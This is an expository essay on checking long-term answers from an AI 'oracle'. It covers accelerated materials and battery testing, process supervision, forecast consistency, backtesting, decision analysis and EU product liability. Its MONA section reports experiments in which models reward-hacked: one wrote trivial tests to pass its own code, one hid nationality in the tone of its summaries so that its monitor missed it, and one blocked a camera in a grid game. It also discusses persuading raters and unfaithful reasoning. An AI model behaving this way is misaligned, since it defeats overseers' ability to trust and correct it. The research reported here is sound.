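Yaguchi and colleagues also found a case in which short tests predicted long lifetimes well. They took welded samples from Grade 91 pipes that had carried steam for about 117,000 hours. They had used tests of a few hundred hours to estimate how much longer such joints would last. They then ran much longer tests at 600 °C and 40 MPa, very close to the power station's conditions, and the joints broke at about the predicted times.

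The logarithm of life varied almost linearly with temperature from 600 to 700 °C, even though, at 40 MPa, some joints broke in the weld itself at 700 °C and in the steel beside it at lower temperatures. The best values of *C* for welded joints ranged from 16 to 21. Yaguchi and colleagues calculate that if other Grade 91 joints fall within that range, their true life should be between 0.75 and 1.45 times the estimate.

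The steel's age probably helped. Yaguchi and colleagues accept that the straight line may not apply to new Grade 91. Their samples had already undergone thirteen years of the slow changes that short tests on new steel miss. The method therefore works well for deciding when to replace an old pipe, but is much weaker support for approving a new alloy.

### High-alumina cement

Concrete made with high-alumina cement reaches its full strength much faster than ordinary concrete. British manufacturers therefore liked it for factory-made beams, which they could take out of the mould and deliver sooner. But the compounds that first form when the cement hardens are unstable. In a process called conversion, they gradually change into denser crystals, which leaves the concrete more porous and weaker.

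Concrete made with high alumina cement loses strength through a chemical change called conversion. Midgley and Midgley (1975), in *The conversion of high alumina cement*, found that the speed of conversion depends on temperature and the proportion of water in the mix, among other things. Strength falls to a minimum and may then recover slightly. A test of the new concrete measures its strength before most of this loss, so engineers deciding whether to use it see a higher strength than it will keep.

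In June 1973 the roof of an empty assembly hall collapsed at a girls' school in Camden, London, as Cooper reported the following year in *COLLAPSE OF ROOFS*. On 8 February 1974 a roof beam fell into the swimming pool of another London school, in Stepney. It gave very little warning, and a second beam fell later, according to Hansard's *cement alumina content*. Investigators from the government's Building Research Establishment found that the concrete had lost strength through conversion and chemicals had then attacked it. They also found serious weakening in the school's gymnasium, which was cooler and drier than the pool, so the problem was not limited to extreme conditions.

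The government advised against structural use of the cement, and structural design codes dropped it in 1975. By May of that year, officials had identified about 22,650 buildings containing it and thought the total might be as high as 50,000, the junior minister Gerald Kaufman told Parliament (Hansard, 1975). They had so far found only 350 that needed repairs, about 1.5 per cent of those identified. Most buildings had enough spare strength to withstand the loss. Even so, owners had trouble selling homes that contained the cement, and engineers had to check beams across the country.

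Specialists expected conversion, unlike the slow changes in Grade 91. Adam Neville, an engineering professor, warned of it in print in 1963. The Institution of Structural Engineers responded by setting up a committee that included Neville. In 1964 the committee concluded that builders could use the cement safely if they took precautions when mixing and curing it and paid attention to heat and damp. Kaufman suggested that builders might have avoided the trouble by always following the conditions in the codes. Neville (2009), in *History of high-alumina cement [Part 2]*, instead blamed ignorance of how the material behaves and "relentless pressure" to sell it as problem-free.

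An accelerated test would have worked well here. Because heat speeds up conversion, engineers could have kept samples warm and wet until they converted, then designed beams for the strength that remained. They would still have needed separate tests for chemical attack, which caused part of the damage at Stepney.

### Concrete designed with AI

AI-designed concrete is already in buildings. In *Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers*, Ge, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model to propose mixes with lower carbon emissions. The five they tested in the laboratory all exceeded the required strength. The supplier Ozinga adapted the formulas to local materials and poured the concrete at a Meta data centre in DeKalb, Illinois. Meta put the reduction in emissions at about 40 per cent compared with typical concrete in the region. In 2025 Meta announced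 another AI-designed mix, developed with the cement company Amrize and used at a data centre in Minnesota, which was also meant to gain strength faster.

The main property measured in this work was compressive strength within weeks of mixing, meaning the load a sample can bear before it is crushed. Builders usually judge concrete at 28 days, which is about 0.13 per cent of a sixty-year service life. The model behind the Illinois mixes was trained on 1,030 public strength measurements, none on concrete more than a year old. It could learn how a recipe affects early strength, but nothing about how the concrete would behave in year thirty.

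Early strength is a poor guide to whether steel bars inside the concrete will rust. Fresh concrete is alkaline, which protects the steel, but carbon dioxide from the air slowly removes this protection from the surface inwards. The depth it reaches grows roughly with the square root of time, *x* = *K*√*t*. If it reaches 5 millimetres in four years, it will take about 100 years to reach bars 25 millimetres down. If a different mix lets it reach 10 millimetres in four years, it will reach the bars in about 25 years.

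Designers often cut concrete's emissions by replacing part of the cement with slag or fly ash, which can let carbon dioxide in faster. Engineers can speed up this process in a chamber with 4 per cent carbon dioxide, about 100 times the level in outdoor air. In the simplest model, seven months in the chamber are equivalent to about sixty years outdoors. But such high concentrations may change the chemistry, so the test may not reproduce what happens outdoors. Frost, road salt and gradual shrinkage need separate tests.

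These mixes are a much smaller risk than high-alumina cement was. Builders have used slag and fly ash for decades, and an AI that only changes the proportions of familiar ingredients can draw on that experience. The experience would help much less if an oracle proposed a binder with new chemistry. The concrete in Illinois is only about five years old, so even a perfect record so far would be little evidence about slow damage.

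### Predicting battery life from early cycles

Batteries wear out quickly enough in the laboratory that researchers can observe many complete lives and train a model on them. For *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) charged and discharged 124 lithium-ion cells until each had fallen to 80 per cent of its rated capacity. This took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Most cells had lost hardly any capacity after 100 cycles, so capacity alone was a poor guide to how long they would last.

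The researchers instead measured how much the charge delivered at each voltage during discharge changed between cycle 10 and cycle 100. Cells in which this change varied more across voltages tended to fail sooner. Using features like this, their model predicted the life of cells outside its training data with an average error of 9.1 per cent, or about 90 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000.

Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) then used early prediction to search for the fast-charging methods that did the least damage to battery cells. They compared 224 methods in 16 days, and estimated that running every cell to the end of its life would have taken more than 500 days.

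Those results came from one type of cell at a steady temperature. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. A model trained on public data from small cylindrical cells predicted the lives of large, flat industrial cells with eight combinations of materials and design. Its error was 7.2 per cent for the average life under given conditions, which is easier to predict than the life of a single cell. A low average error can also hide a few cells that fail very early, and those may matter most for safety.

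Differences between driving and laboratory conditions can change a battery's lifetime by more than the model's error. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (Geslin et al., 2024) reports tests of 92 cells over about two years. Cells discharged in the uneven way typical of driving lasted up to 38 per cent longer than cells discharged at a constant current with the same average. A model trained only on constant currents could therefore greatly underestimate how long a battery will last in a car.

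A battery-life estimate from accelerated tests could be too optimistic, because batteries age even when idle. A laboratory can put a cell through 1,000 fast cycles in about six weeks, while a driver who uses two full charges a week would take almost ten years. The laboratory cell therefore has hardly any idle time in which to age. Carmakers can partly correct for this by measuring batteries in cars already on the road, but the oldest of those batteries, which provide the most evidence about slow ageing, also have the oldest designs.

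## Judging an answer by its reasoning and consistency

When the oracle names its molecule, nobody has yet given the molecule to a patient or measured any blood markers. People can still examine the oracle's reasons, compare the answer with its other answers, and check how similar systems did on old questions with known results. These checks take days or weeks, so they could at least help people decide which molecules to test first.

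### Supervising the steps

Process supervision means grading or rewarding a system for the quality of its reasoning steps before the outcome is known. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for it in 2022. They pointed out that people often trust a plan without seeing similar plans succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the order in which it would unfold.

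Stuhlmüller and Byun's main argument is that if developers train only on outcomes, AI will probably improve faster at holding people's attention than at advising governments. Outcomes are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos, but they are expensive or impossible to collect for many policy decisions and for forecasts over decades, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking a long task into short steps that each make sense alone, so that people can demonstrate and grade every step. They also expect this to be safer, because training that doesn't reward measured outcomes gives a system no incentive to tamper with the measurements.

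For the ten-year drug, the oracle might first name a protein that drives the disease, then design a molecule that blocks it, then predict the side effects. A biologist could check in an afternoon whether the experiments the oracle cites exist and support the claim about the protein, but only the trial can show whether blocking the protein helps patients.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues tested process supervision in mathematics. They trained verifiers, models that estimate how likely a solution is to be right. Some learned from whether the final answer was correct, and another from people's judgements of every step. Training on the steps improved performance by about 8 per cent. But the researchers could measure this only because they already had the answers to the problems, so the result is weak evidence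 about drugs.

The reasoning a model writes may also differ from its real reason for an answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper on answering scientific questions, points out that nobody can verify that a model's written steps were necessary to its conclusion. An oracle could pick a molecule for one reason and write a different justification that biologists would like better.

Knowing how an answer turned out may bias a grader's view of its reasoning. In the Apodex report, Wang and colleagues guard against this by showing the grader only the record of what the system did, without the outcome or the system's identity. The grader scores six abilities, including considering alternatives, supporting claims with evidence and correcting one's own errors.

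### MONA

Grading each step doesn't stop a system from pursuing outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take steps whose only use is to make later ones score well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the reward for each step is:

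*r* = *r*_I + *r*_A

Here *r*_I is the step's immediate reward, and *r*_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. Because the overseer predicts each step's usefulness, the reward is available at once even if the result takes ten years.

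In the first experiment, a small version of Google's Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the difficult cases. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. After about 500 rounds, when asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score but did better on a separate set of good tests, although both models received the same kind of feedback.

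An oracle that chose both the early indicator and the drug could cheat in the same way, by picking a blood marker that is easy to raise and then a molecule that raises it. Under MONA, the oracle's reward for choosing a marker would depend only on how well experts thought the marker tracked the disease.

In the second experiment, a model summarised invented loan applications and accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone, while another model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

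With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. It learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to infer their nationality from the tone. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions. The monitor read the full summaries without detecting this code in the tone, so reading an oracle's reasoning closely may not be enough to catch this kind of cheating.

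The third experiment was a simple grid game in which the system was meant to push one box into a hole but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the system cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training, but that after MONA it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

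That success relied on perfect approval, which the researchers had calculated from an ideal strategy. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good behaviour. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure is probably due to too little training. It is still unclear whether a learned overseer can be good enough.

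### Persuasion and lost ability

People can approve a step that is persuasive but wrong. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives a system no incentive to control later rewards, but they also show that the system still has an incentive to influence the approval, which it could do by convincing a rater that a bad step will turn out well.

In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, training a model on human ratings raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 41 to 65 per cent. Suppose that training an oracle this way had the same effect on the share of bad drugs that a panel of pharmacologists approves, and that the panel approves 90 per cent of working drugs both before and after the training. If 20 per cent of all the drugs work, an approved drug would have a 35 per cent chance of working before the training, but only a 26 per cent chance after it. The panel would still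 be worth its small cost, but it couldn't replace the trial.

Showing the panel simulated results might improve its judgement, but it could also let the system cheat. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loans, basing approval on the decision a fixed model made after reading the summary. The system soon learned to sway the fixed model through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. They therefore prefer foresight to hindsight for future superhuman systems, and would use other methods against persuasion.

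Simulated hindsight is probably safer where the system can't influence the simulated result. It made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot more honest, but that chatbot had no way to change a television's screen resolution. The loan system could change the decision that determined its score.

A model trained with MONA may also miss abilities it would have learned from outcomes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Similarly, a panel that insisted on a known mechanism would have rejected aspirin, which doctors used for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

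In theory, the loss is limited. If the approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after each possible step, a perfectly trained MONA system will do at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues still don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think the risks it addresses are not yet large enough to justify the loss. Ought had made a similar concession about process supervision in general, noting that in image recognition and language, systems trained as a whole on outcomes replaced more structured ones and performed much better.

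### Are outcomes harder to learn from?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that process supervision has a smaller statistical advantage over outcome supervision than it seems to. The advantage seems larger because an outcome gives one score for a long chain of steps, so the learner can't easily tell which step deserves the credit.

Suppose a learner has *n* records of past attempts, each with *H* steps and a single total score. It estimates a score for each step so that the estimates add up to the totals as closely as possible. When it uses these estimates to judge a new strategy, its error is at most proportional to:

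*H*^(3/2) × √(*C*/*n*)

(This leaves out a term for the number of scoring rules the learner chooses among.) *C* measures how much more often the new strategy takes any particular step than that step appears in the old records.

Suppose a drug development plan involves thirty separate choices, and past researchers made each choice half the time, independently of the others. Only about one record in a billion would contain all thirty, but each choice appears in half the records, so *C* is 2. The learner needs good coverage of each step, not of the whole plan. It may still need more records than a learner with a score for every step, but the number of extra records grows as a power of *H* instead of exponentially.

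The theorem therefore weakens the statistical case for paying experts to grade steps when there are many finished trials to learn from. It doesn't affect Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument about long waits, because the formula assumes that the outcomes are already known, and for an oracle's own ten-year answers *n* is zero until the ten years have passed.

### Checking forecasts against each other

If a model gives a drug a 60 per cent chance of passing Phase III and a 70 per cent chance of approval, and approval requires passing, at least one number is wrong. Readers can see this before the trial ends, because an event can't be more likely than something it requires. Whoever writes the questions has to make sure that the requirement holds, since the FDA has at least once given a cancer drug full approval despite a negative trial.

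*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds an automatic test from ten rules of this kind and measures each violation by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a trader can bet at the model's odds. She charges 70 cents for a promise to pay $1 if the drug is approved, and pays 60 cents for a promise of $1 if it passes Phase III. She makes at least 10 cents whatever happens, because the two payments cancel out if the drug is approved, neither is due if it fails Phase III, and she collects $1 if it passes without being approved.

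Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices move as the trader bets, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. For forecasts *a* of approval and *b* of passing, with *a* greater than *b*, it works out at:

−2 ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)))

With 0.7 and 0.6 this comes to about 0.011. They count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, so the model would narrowly fail.

Another of the ten rules connects a distant forecast with an early one. Suppose the model gives the drug a 20 per cent chance of working and a 50 per cent chance of improving a blood marker within a year. It also gives the drug a 50 per cent chance of working if the marker improves and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The last three figures imply an overall chance of (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 30 per cent, not 20. People can also start checking the marker forecasts after a year.

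Consistency seems to help predict accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested language models available in 2024 on questions that resolved within months, and the more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency rules, such as one about conditional probabilities, but other rules were of little use for predicting accuracy.

Models differ less on the easiest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did very well on two of these, one of which was whether they gave bitcoin a lower chance of exceeding $220,000 than of exceeding $200,000. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a research review, describes substantial violations on wider sets of checks, even by models that reason at length before answering.

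### Making forecasts consistent

Chandak and colleagues found that training reduced violations in their model's long-term forecasts by 15 per cent on the trading measure. However, the model's forecasts for a question and its opposite became less consistent.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't automatically make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that adjusted its answers to related questions to make them consistent. It improved on the consistency rules they had targeted but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

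Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the forecaster's reasoning. They asked a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 groups of related questions, then trained a smaller model to read all its reasoning and revise the probabilities. Consistency violations fell by 82 to 90 per cent, and the Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the smaller model saw only the probabilities, the score improved by only 2.7 per cent. So written reasoning can contain useful information even if nobody can show that it caused the original forecast.

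Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts. This removed every violation but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse.

No consistency check can catch a coherent set of false beliefs. Suppose the oracle wrongly believes that a certain protein drives the disease. It gives a drug that blocks the protein a 60 per cent chance of passing Phase III, a 40 per cent chance of failing and a 50 per cent chance of approval, and it is equally hopeful about other drugs that block the protein. These forecasts are consistent, but if the protein plays no part in the disease, the true chances of success are close to zero. Asking a hundred more questions would not reveal the error, because the oracle would answer them from the same false belief. Forcing it to be consistent could even make its answers less accurate, if it gave up a justified doubt about one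 drug to match its confidence in the rest.

### Backtesting

People need real outcomes to catch false beliefs. Like training on past news, backtesting provides them without the wait by using events that happened after a model's training text ends. For example, a model trained only on text from 2015 or earlier could forecast which of the drugs then entering trials would win approval within ten years, and researchers could score hundreds of these forecasts in an afternoon.

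Later knowledge is difficult to keep out of backtests. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtests are hard to trust when developers don't say clearly what a model's training text contained. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead bias in pretrained language models*, found signs of later knowledge when models predicted companies' risks and election winners from older documents. They also found problems with instructions meant to prevent this, so telling a model to ignore what it knows may not help.

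Knowledge of the outcome can also enter through web searches. Yuan and colleagues let their forecaster see only news published before each question's release, but filters like this may miss pages edited later. The questions themselves can give hints, as Chandak and colleagues found with their news articles. A brand name suggests that a drug reached the market, so a fair question would use the drug's laboratory code. A list of old drugs taken from a modern textbook will contain too many successes.

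Even a small leak can look like skill. Suppose 20 of 100 old drugs worked, and a model that can't tell which ones gives each a 20 per cent chance. Its Brier score is 0.16. If it has memorised the results for ten typical drugs and forecasts those perfectly, its score improves to 0.144. That 10 per cent improvement is slightly larger than the one Yuan and colleagues achieved with their whole method.

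Developers can also leak results by adjusting a system until it does well on the test. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues trained on questions that had resolved before March 2026, tuned the system on questions from March and April, and tested it on questions released from May to July. The test questions appeared after the model they trained was released.

This design is careful, but it can cover only a few months. A ten-year backtest needs a model trained from scratch on data that excludes the last decade of biology. A good result would support the developers' training method. It would be weaker evidence about a newer version's answer, especially for a drug whose mechanism nobody had discovered in 2015.

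### Forecasts over decades

There is little good evidence on how accurate even human forecasts are over ten years or more. *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy, 2019) found that most old forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, one of the few proper tests, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no short-run advantage.

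This suggests that short-range skill gives some indication of where long-range skill will last. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, which makes distant forecasts easier. If only 3 per cent of countries see a change, a forecaster who gives every country a 3 per cent chance gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.03 without knowing anything about them. Predicting whether a drug with a 20 per cent chance of working will succeed is harder, and the drug's biology has little in common with world politics.

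Good calibration on short-term questions could also hide errors that grow over time. Suppose a model gives a government programme a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, when the true figure is 90. Over one year the forecast is wrong by 5 percentage points, and distinguishing that error from chance would take about 150 such questions. Over ten years the model would forecast a 60 per cent chance of survival, when the true figure is 35. A model can also be right about every early year and wrong about the later ones, for example when a drug's side effects begin in year nine.

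Nobody has directly tested whether language models that are well calibrated over weeks stay so over decades, because the models are too new. Paleka and colleagues have taken a modest step toward such a test by preparing 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. When those forecasts resolve, researchers will be able to see whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate about events up to four years away.

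## Using an answer before the verdict

Even with early indicators, accelerated tests and checks on the reasoning, people will often have to decide whether to use an answer before they know if it is right. Waiting protects them from a bad answer, but they lose years of benefit if the answer is good.

### When to act and when to wait

Suppose an answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right. It yields 10 units of benefit a year if it is right and costs 20 units a year if it is wrong, and the verdict will arrive in ten years whether or not people use the answer. After that, everyone will use a right answer and nobody will use a wrong one, so the decision affects only the first ten years and any harm left over from them. On average, acting now gains:

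(0.9 × 10 × 10) − (0.1 × 20 × 10) = 70 units

A wrong answer may go on doing harm after people stop using it. If that lasting harm is *H* units, acting gains 70 − 0.1*H* and waiting gains nothing, so waiting is better only if *H* is more than 700. That is three and a half times the 200 units of harm that a wrong answer does while people are using it.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *b* the yearly benefit, *c* the yearly cost and *T* the wait in years. Then:

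gain from acting = *T*[*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *p*)*H*

Without lasting harm, acting is better than waiting, however long the wait, because acting gains 7 units a year. If lasting harm grows steadily with use, as committed harm did in the exposure model, acting is still better as long as each year of use adds less than 70 units of lasting harm.

With the figures assumed earlier, the oracle's drug has a 90 per cent chance of working once it has passed one trial, so the calculation could apply to the choice between selling it at that point and waiting for a second ten-year trial. Before the first trial, the drug has only a 20 per cent chance of working, and giving it to everyone then would lose 140 units on average.

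### When the probability is uncertain

An oracle's stated 90 per cent may be too high or too low, and the decision is very sensitive to the true figure:

| Chance that the answer is right | Average gain from acting, before lasting harm | Lasting harm above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85 | 1,700 |
| 90% | 70 | 700 |
| 80% | 40 | 200 |
| 70% | 10 | 33 |
| 60% | −20 | Waiting is always better |

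Lowering the probability from 90 to 80 per cent reduces the average gain by less than half, but it cuts the lasting harm that people can accept from 700 units to 200. Nobody can quickly check an oracle's calibration on ten-year questions, so its users should consider whether they would still act at a lower probability.

If people will learn nothing more before the verdict, only the average probability matters. Suppose there is a five in six chance that the oracle is right 98 per cent of the time on this kind of question, and a one in six chance that it is right only half the time. The average is still 90 per cent, and acting still gains 70 units.

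The choice changes if a one-year study could show which kind of oracle it is. People who act at once, and stop if the study goes badly, gain 77.5 units on average, while people who wait for the study gain 70.5. Waiting therefore means gaining 7 fewer units, but it reduces the chance of ever using a wrong answer from 10 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. If even one year of use causes the full lasting harm, waiting is better once that harm exceeds 84 units. A short delay that brings useful evidence can therefore be worthwhile when a ten-year delay would not be.

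### When nobody can remove the product

A bad building material would stay in the walls after the verdict. If it did 20 units of harm a year for the remaining fifty years of a sixty-year life, the lasting harm would be 1,000 units, and acting would lose 30 units on average. Acting would produce an average gain only if the material had less than 35 years left after the verdict. If owners could remove the material at no cost, acting would gain 70 units on average, which suggests how valuable the advice to prefer reversible solutions can be.

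The result also depends on discounting. A rate of 3 per cent a year reduces the present value of harm in later decades so much that acting gains about 21 units. Discounting may be reasonable for repair bills, but many people would object to giving an injury less weight because it happens later.

Owners can sometimes pay to remove a product, as some schools did with aerated concrete. If removal costs less than leaving the product in place, the lasting harm is the cost of removal.

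### When only use can produce the verdict

The calculation so far assumes that the verdict arrives whether or not people use the answer. If the verdict can come only from use, people who wait ten years will know no more than they did at the start. If a right answer would stay useful for another twenty years after the verdict, the average gain from finding out rises by 0.9 × 10 × 20 = 180 units. Then, if the only options are to use the answer everywhere or never use it, using it is better unless the lasting harm exceeds 2,500 units.

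A pilot is usually a better choice than either. If the lasting harm is 1,000 units, using the answer everywhere gains 150 units on average, while first trying it on 1 per cent of people gains nearly 180. The pilot gives up most of the benefit in the first ten years but avoids most of the lasting harm.

The group given the drug has to be large enough to show the harm. If two million people could take the drug, 1 per cent of them is 20,000, enough to expect 20 cases of an illness that affects 1 user in 1,000. Someone also has to keep in touch with those 20,000 people for as long as the illness takes to appear.

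### Fifteen years of follow-up

Doctors already do this with gene and cell therapies. In CAR-T therapy, a laboratory adds a gene to a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, so that they recognise and attack a blood cancer. A virus usually inserts the gene into the cell's DNA, and if the gene lands in the wrong place, it could make the cell cancerous.

The FDA's *Long Term Follow-up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends that companies study such delayed effects. For the highest-risk products, such as those that use a lentivirus to insert genes, the FDA advises observing patients for 15 years, with yearly examinations for at least five years and then yearly questions for ten, according to *Regulation of Regenerative Medicines* from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. For adeno-associated viruses, which rarely insert their genes into DNA, the FDA suggests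 up to five years, according to Mondaq. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA made 15-year studies a condition of approving CAR-T therapies.

The FDA approved the first CAR T-cell therapy in August 2017. In November 2023 it announced that it was investigating new T-cell cancers in patients who had received these therapies. The agency considered the risk relevant to all six approved products but thought their benefits still outweighed it, according to *FDA Investigating Risk of T-Cell Malignancy Following Certain CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2023) from AABB, a professional body for blood and cell therapies.

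By January 2024 the count was 22 cases among some 27,000 patients, according to PharmaVoice, and involved five of the six products. The FDA wrote to the manufacturers on 19 January. By April it was requiring a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, for all six (AABB, 2024). The FDA now wants doctors to monitor these patients for new cancers for life, rather than for the original 15 years.

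The cancer was so rare, at 22 cases in 27,000 patients (about 1 in 1,200), that doctors had to treat thousands of people before it stood out. At that rate, a trial of 100 patients would have no cases 92 per cent of the time. The time the cancers took to develop can explain only part of the six-year delay, because CancerNetwork's *FDA Mandates New CAR T-Cell Therapy Boxed Warnings in Hematologic Cancers* reports that some developed within weeks of treatment.

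CancerNetwork also gives a much larger figure, 4.3 per cent, for second cancers of all kinds. That is the percentage of 12,394 side-effect reports that were of second cancers, so it doesn't measure a patient's risk of getting one.

The true risk from the therapy could be higher than 1 in 1,200, because doctors may not have reported every case and recently treated patients could still fall ill. It could also be lower, because earlier chemotherapy can cause second cancers too. Most specialists thought the risk was no greater than with other cancer treatments, according to The Hospitalist. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes two of the products, told RAPS that it had seen no T-cell cancers carrying the added receptor in more than 4,700 patients and had found no causal link. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is consistent with a risk of up to about 1 in 1,600, and it covers only the years so far.

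The FDA was probably right not to wait 15 years before approving CAR-T, since many of the patients had few other treatments left and would have died in the meantime. But if 5 per cent of patients drop out of follow-up each year, only 46 per cent remain after 15 years. And the guidance covers only gene therapies, whose lasting changes to the body give regulators a reason to expect late effects. The oracle's drug is an ordinary molecule, so nobody would have to follow its users for that long unless regulators extended the practice.

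### Who pays when a fault appears late

The European Union is about to change its rules on compensation for faulty products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and some law firms still give that date, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

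An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. They also must sue within ten years of the company placing the product on the market. The directive extends this limit to 25 years if the person could not sue in time because the injury was slow to appear.

A patient who fell ill ten years after taking the oracle's drug would therefore still have time to claim. If the same rules had applied to DES, most of the daughters who developed cancer between the ages of 15 and 22 could have claimed, but a daughter who learned at 30 that she was infertile would have been too late.

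The extension seems to cover injuries that take years to appear, but not defects that do. If a roof made of the oracle's building material collapsed in year fifteen, it would hurt people immediately, so the ten-year deadline would apply and they could not claim under the directive. They may still have claims under other national laws, for example if they can show that someone was negligent.

Even a claim made in time can fail. Under the "development risk" defence, a company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible to anyone while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence fits answers that fail years later well, because they pass every check that people know how to make. Courts might one day have to decide whether accessible knowledge includes the answer an oracle would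 have given if the company had asked it about side effects.

Countries can limit or exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, and that Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) list nine countries that have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions. They also note that Germany's draft law left certain medicines to a separate drug law. A patient's chance of compensation for the same late side effect could therefore depend on where they live.

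### How far countries have got

All 27 member states have to pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress.

Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Latvia's parliament adopted its own two days later, according to Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. That makes at least five countries. In *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, Eversheds Sutherland counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished but agrees that many countries will probably miss the deadline. Sweden is likely to miss it by about three weeks, since the proposed starting date in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger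 ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) is 1 January 2027.

Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't use the directive to sue a private company.

### Is an answer a product?

An oracle's developer would be a manufacturer under these rules, but the oracle's answers may not be products. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the pre-publication text of the same law, classes AI systems as products, including those that people use over the internet, but excludes information. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of printed advice in 2021. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

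A drug formula that an oracle writes out for chemists therefore seems to count as information. But the directive covers "digital manufacturing files", which contain what a machine needs to make an object. The rules could therefore apply to a recipe for a beam if it is a file for a 3D printer, but not if it is text for an engineer.

An injured patient could instead argue that the oracle is defective software. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink when someone else, such as the drug company, also contributed to the harm, which would help the patient's case. But the patient would have to show that the oracle was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong answer is weak evidence of that. Even if the oracle is right that each of its drugs has a 90 per cent chance of working, around one in ten should fail.

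Courts can ease the burden of proof when a case is too complex for the injured person to prove in the usual way, and the preamble gives AI as an example. We won't know how far they would go with an oracle's answer until they have decided some cases. The patient's simpler option is to sue the company that sold the drug, which could then try to recover the money from the oracle's developer under their contract. The children in the housing policy example would have no such claim, because a policy isn't a product and the directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

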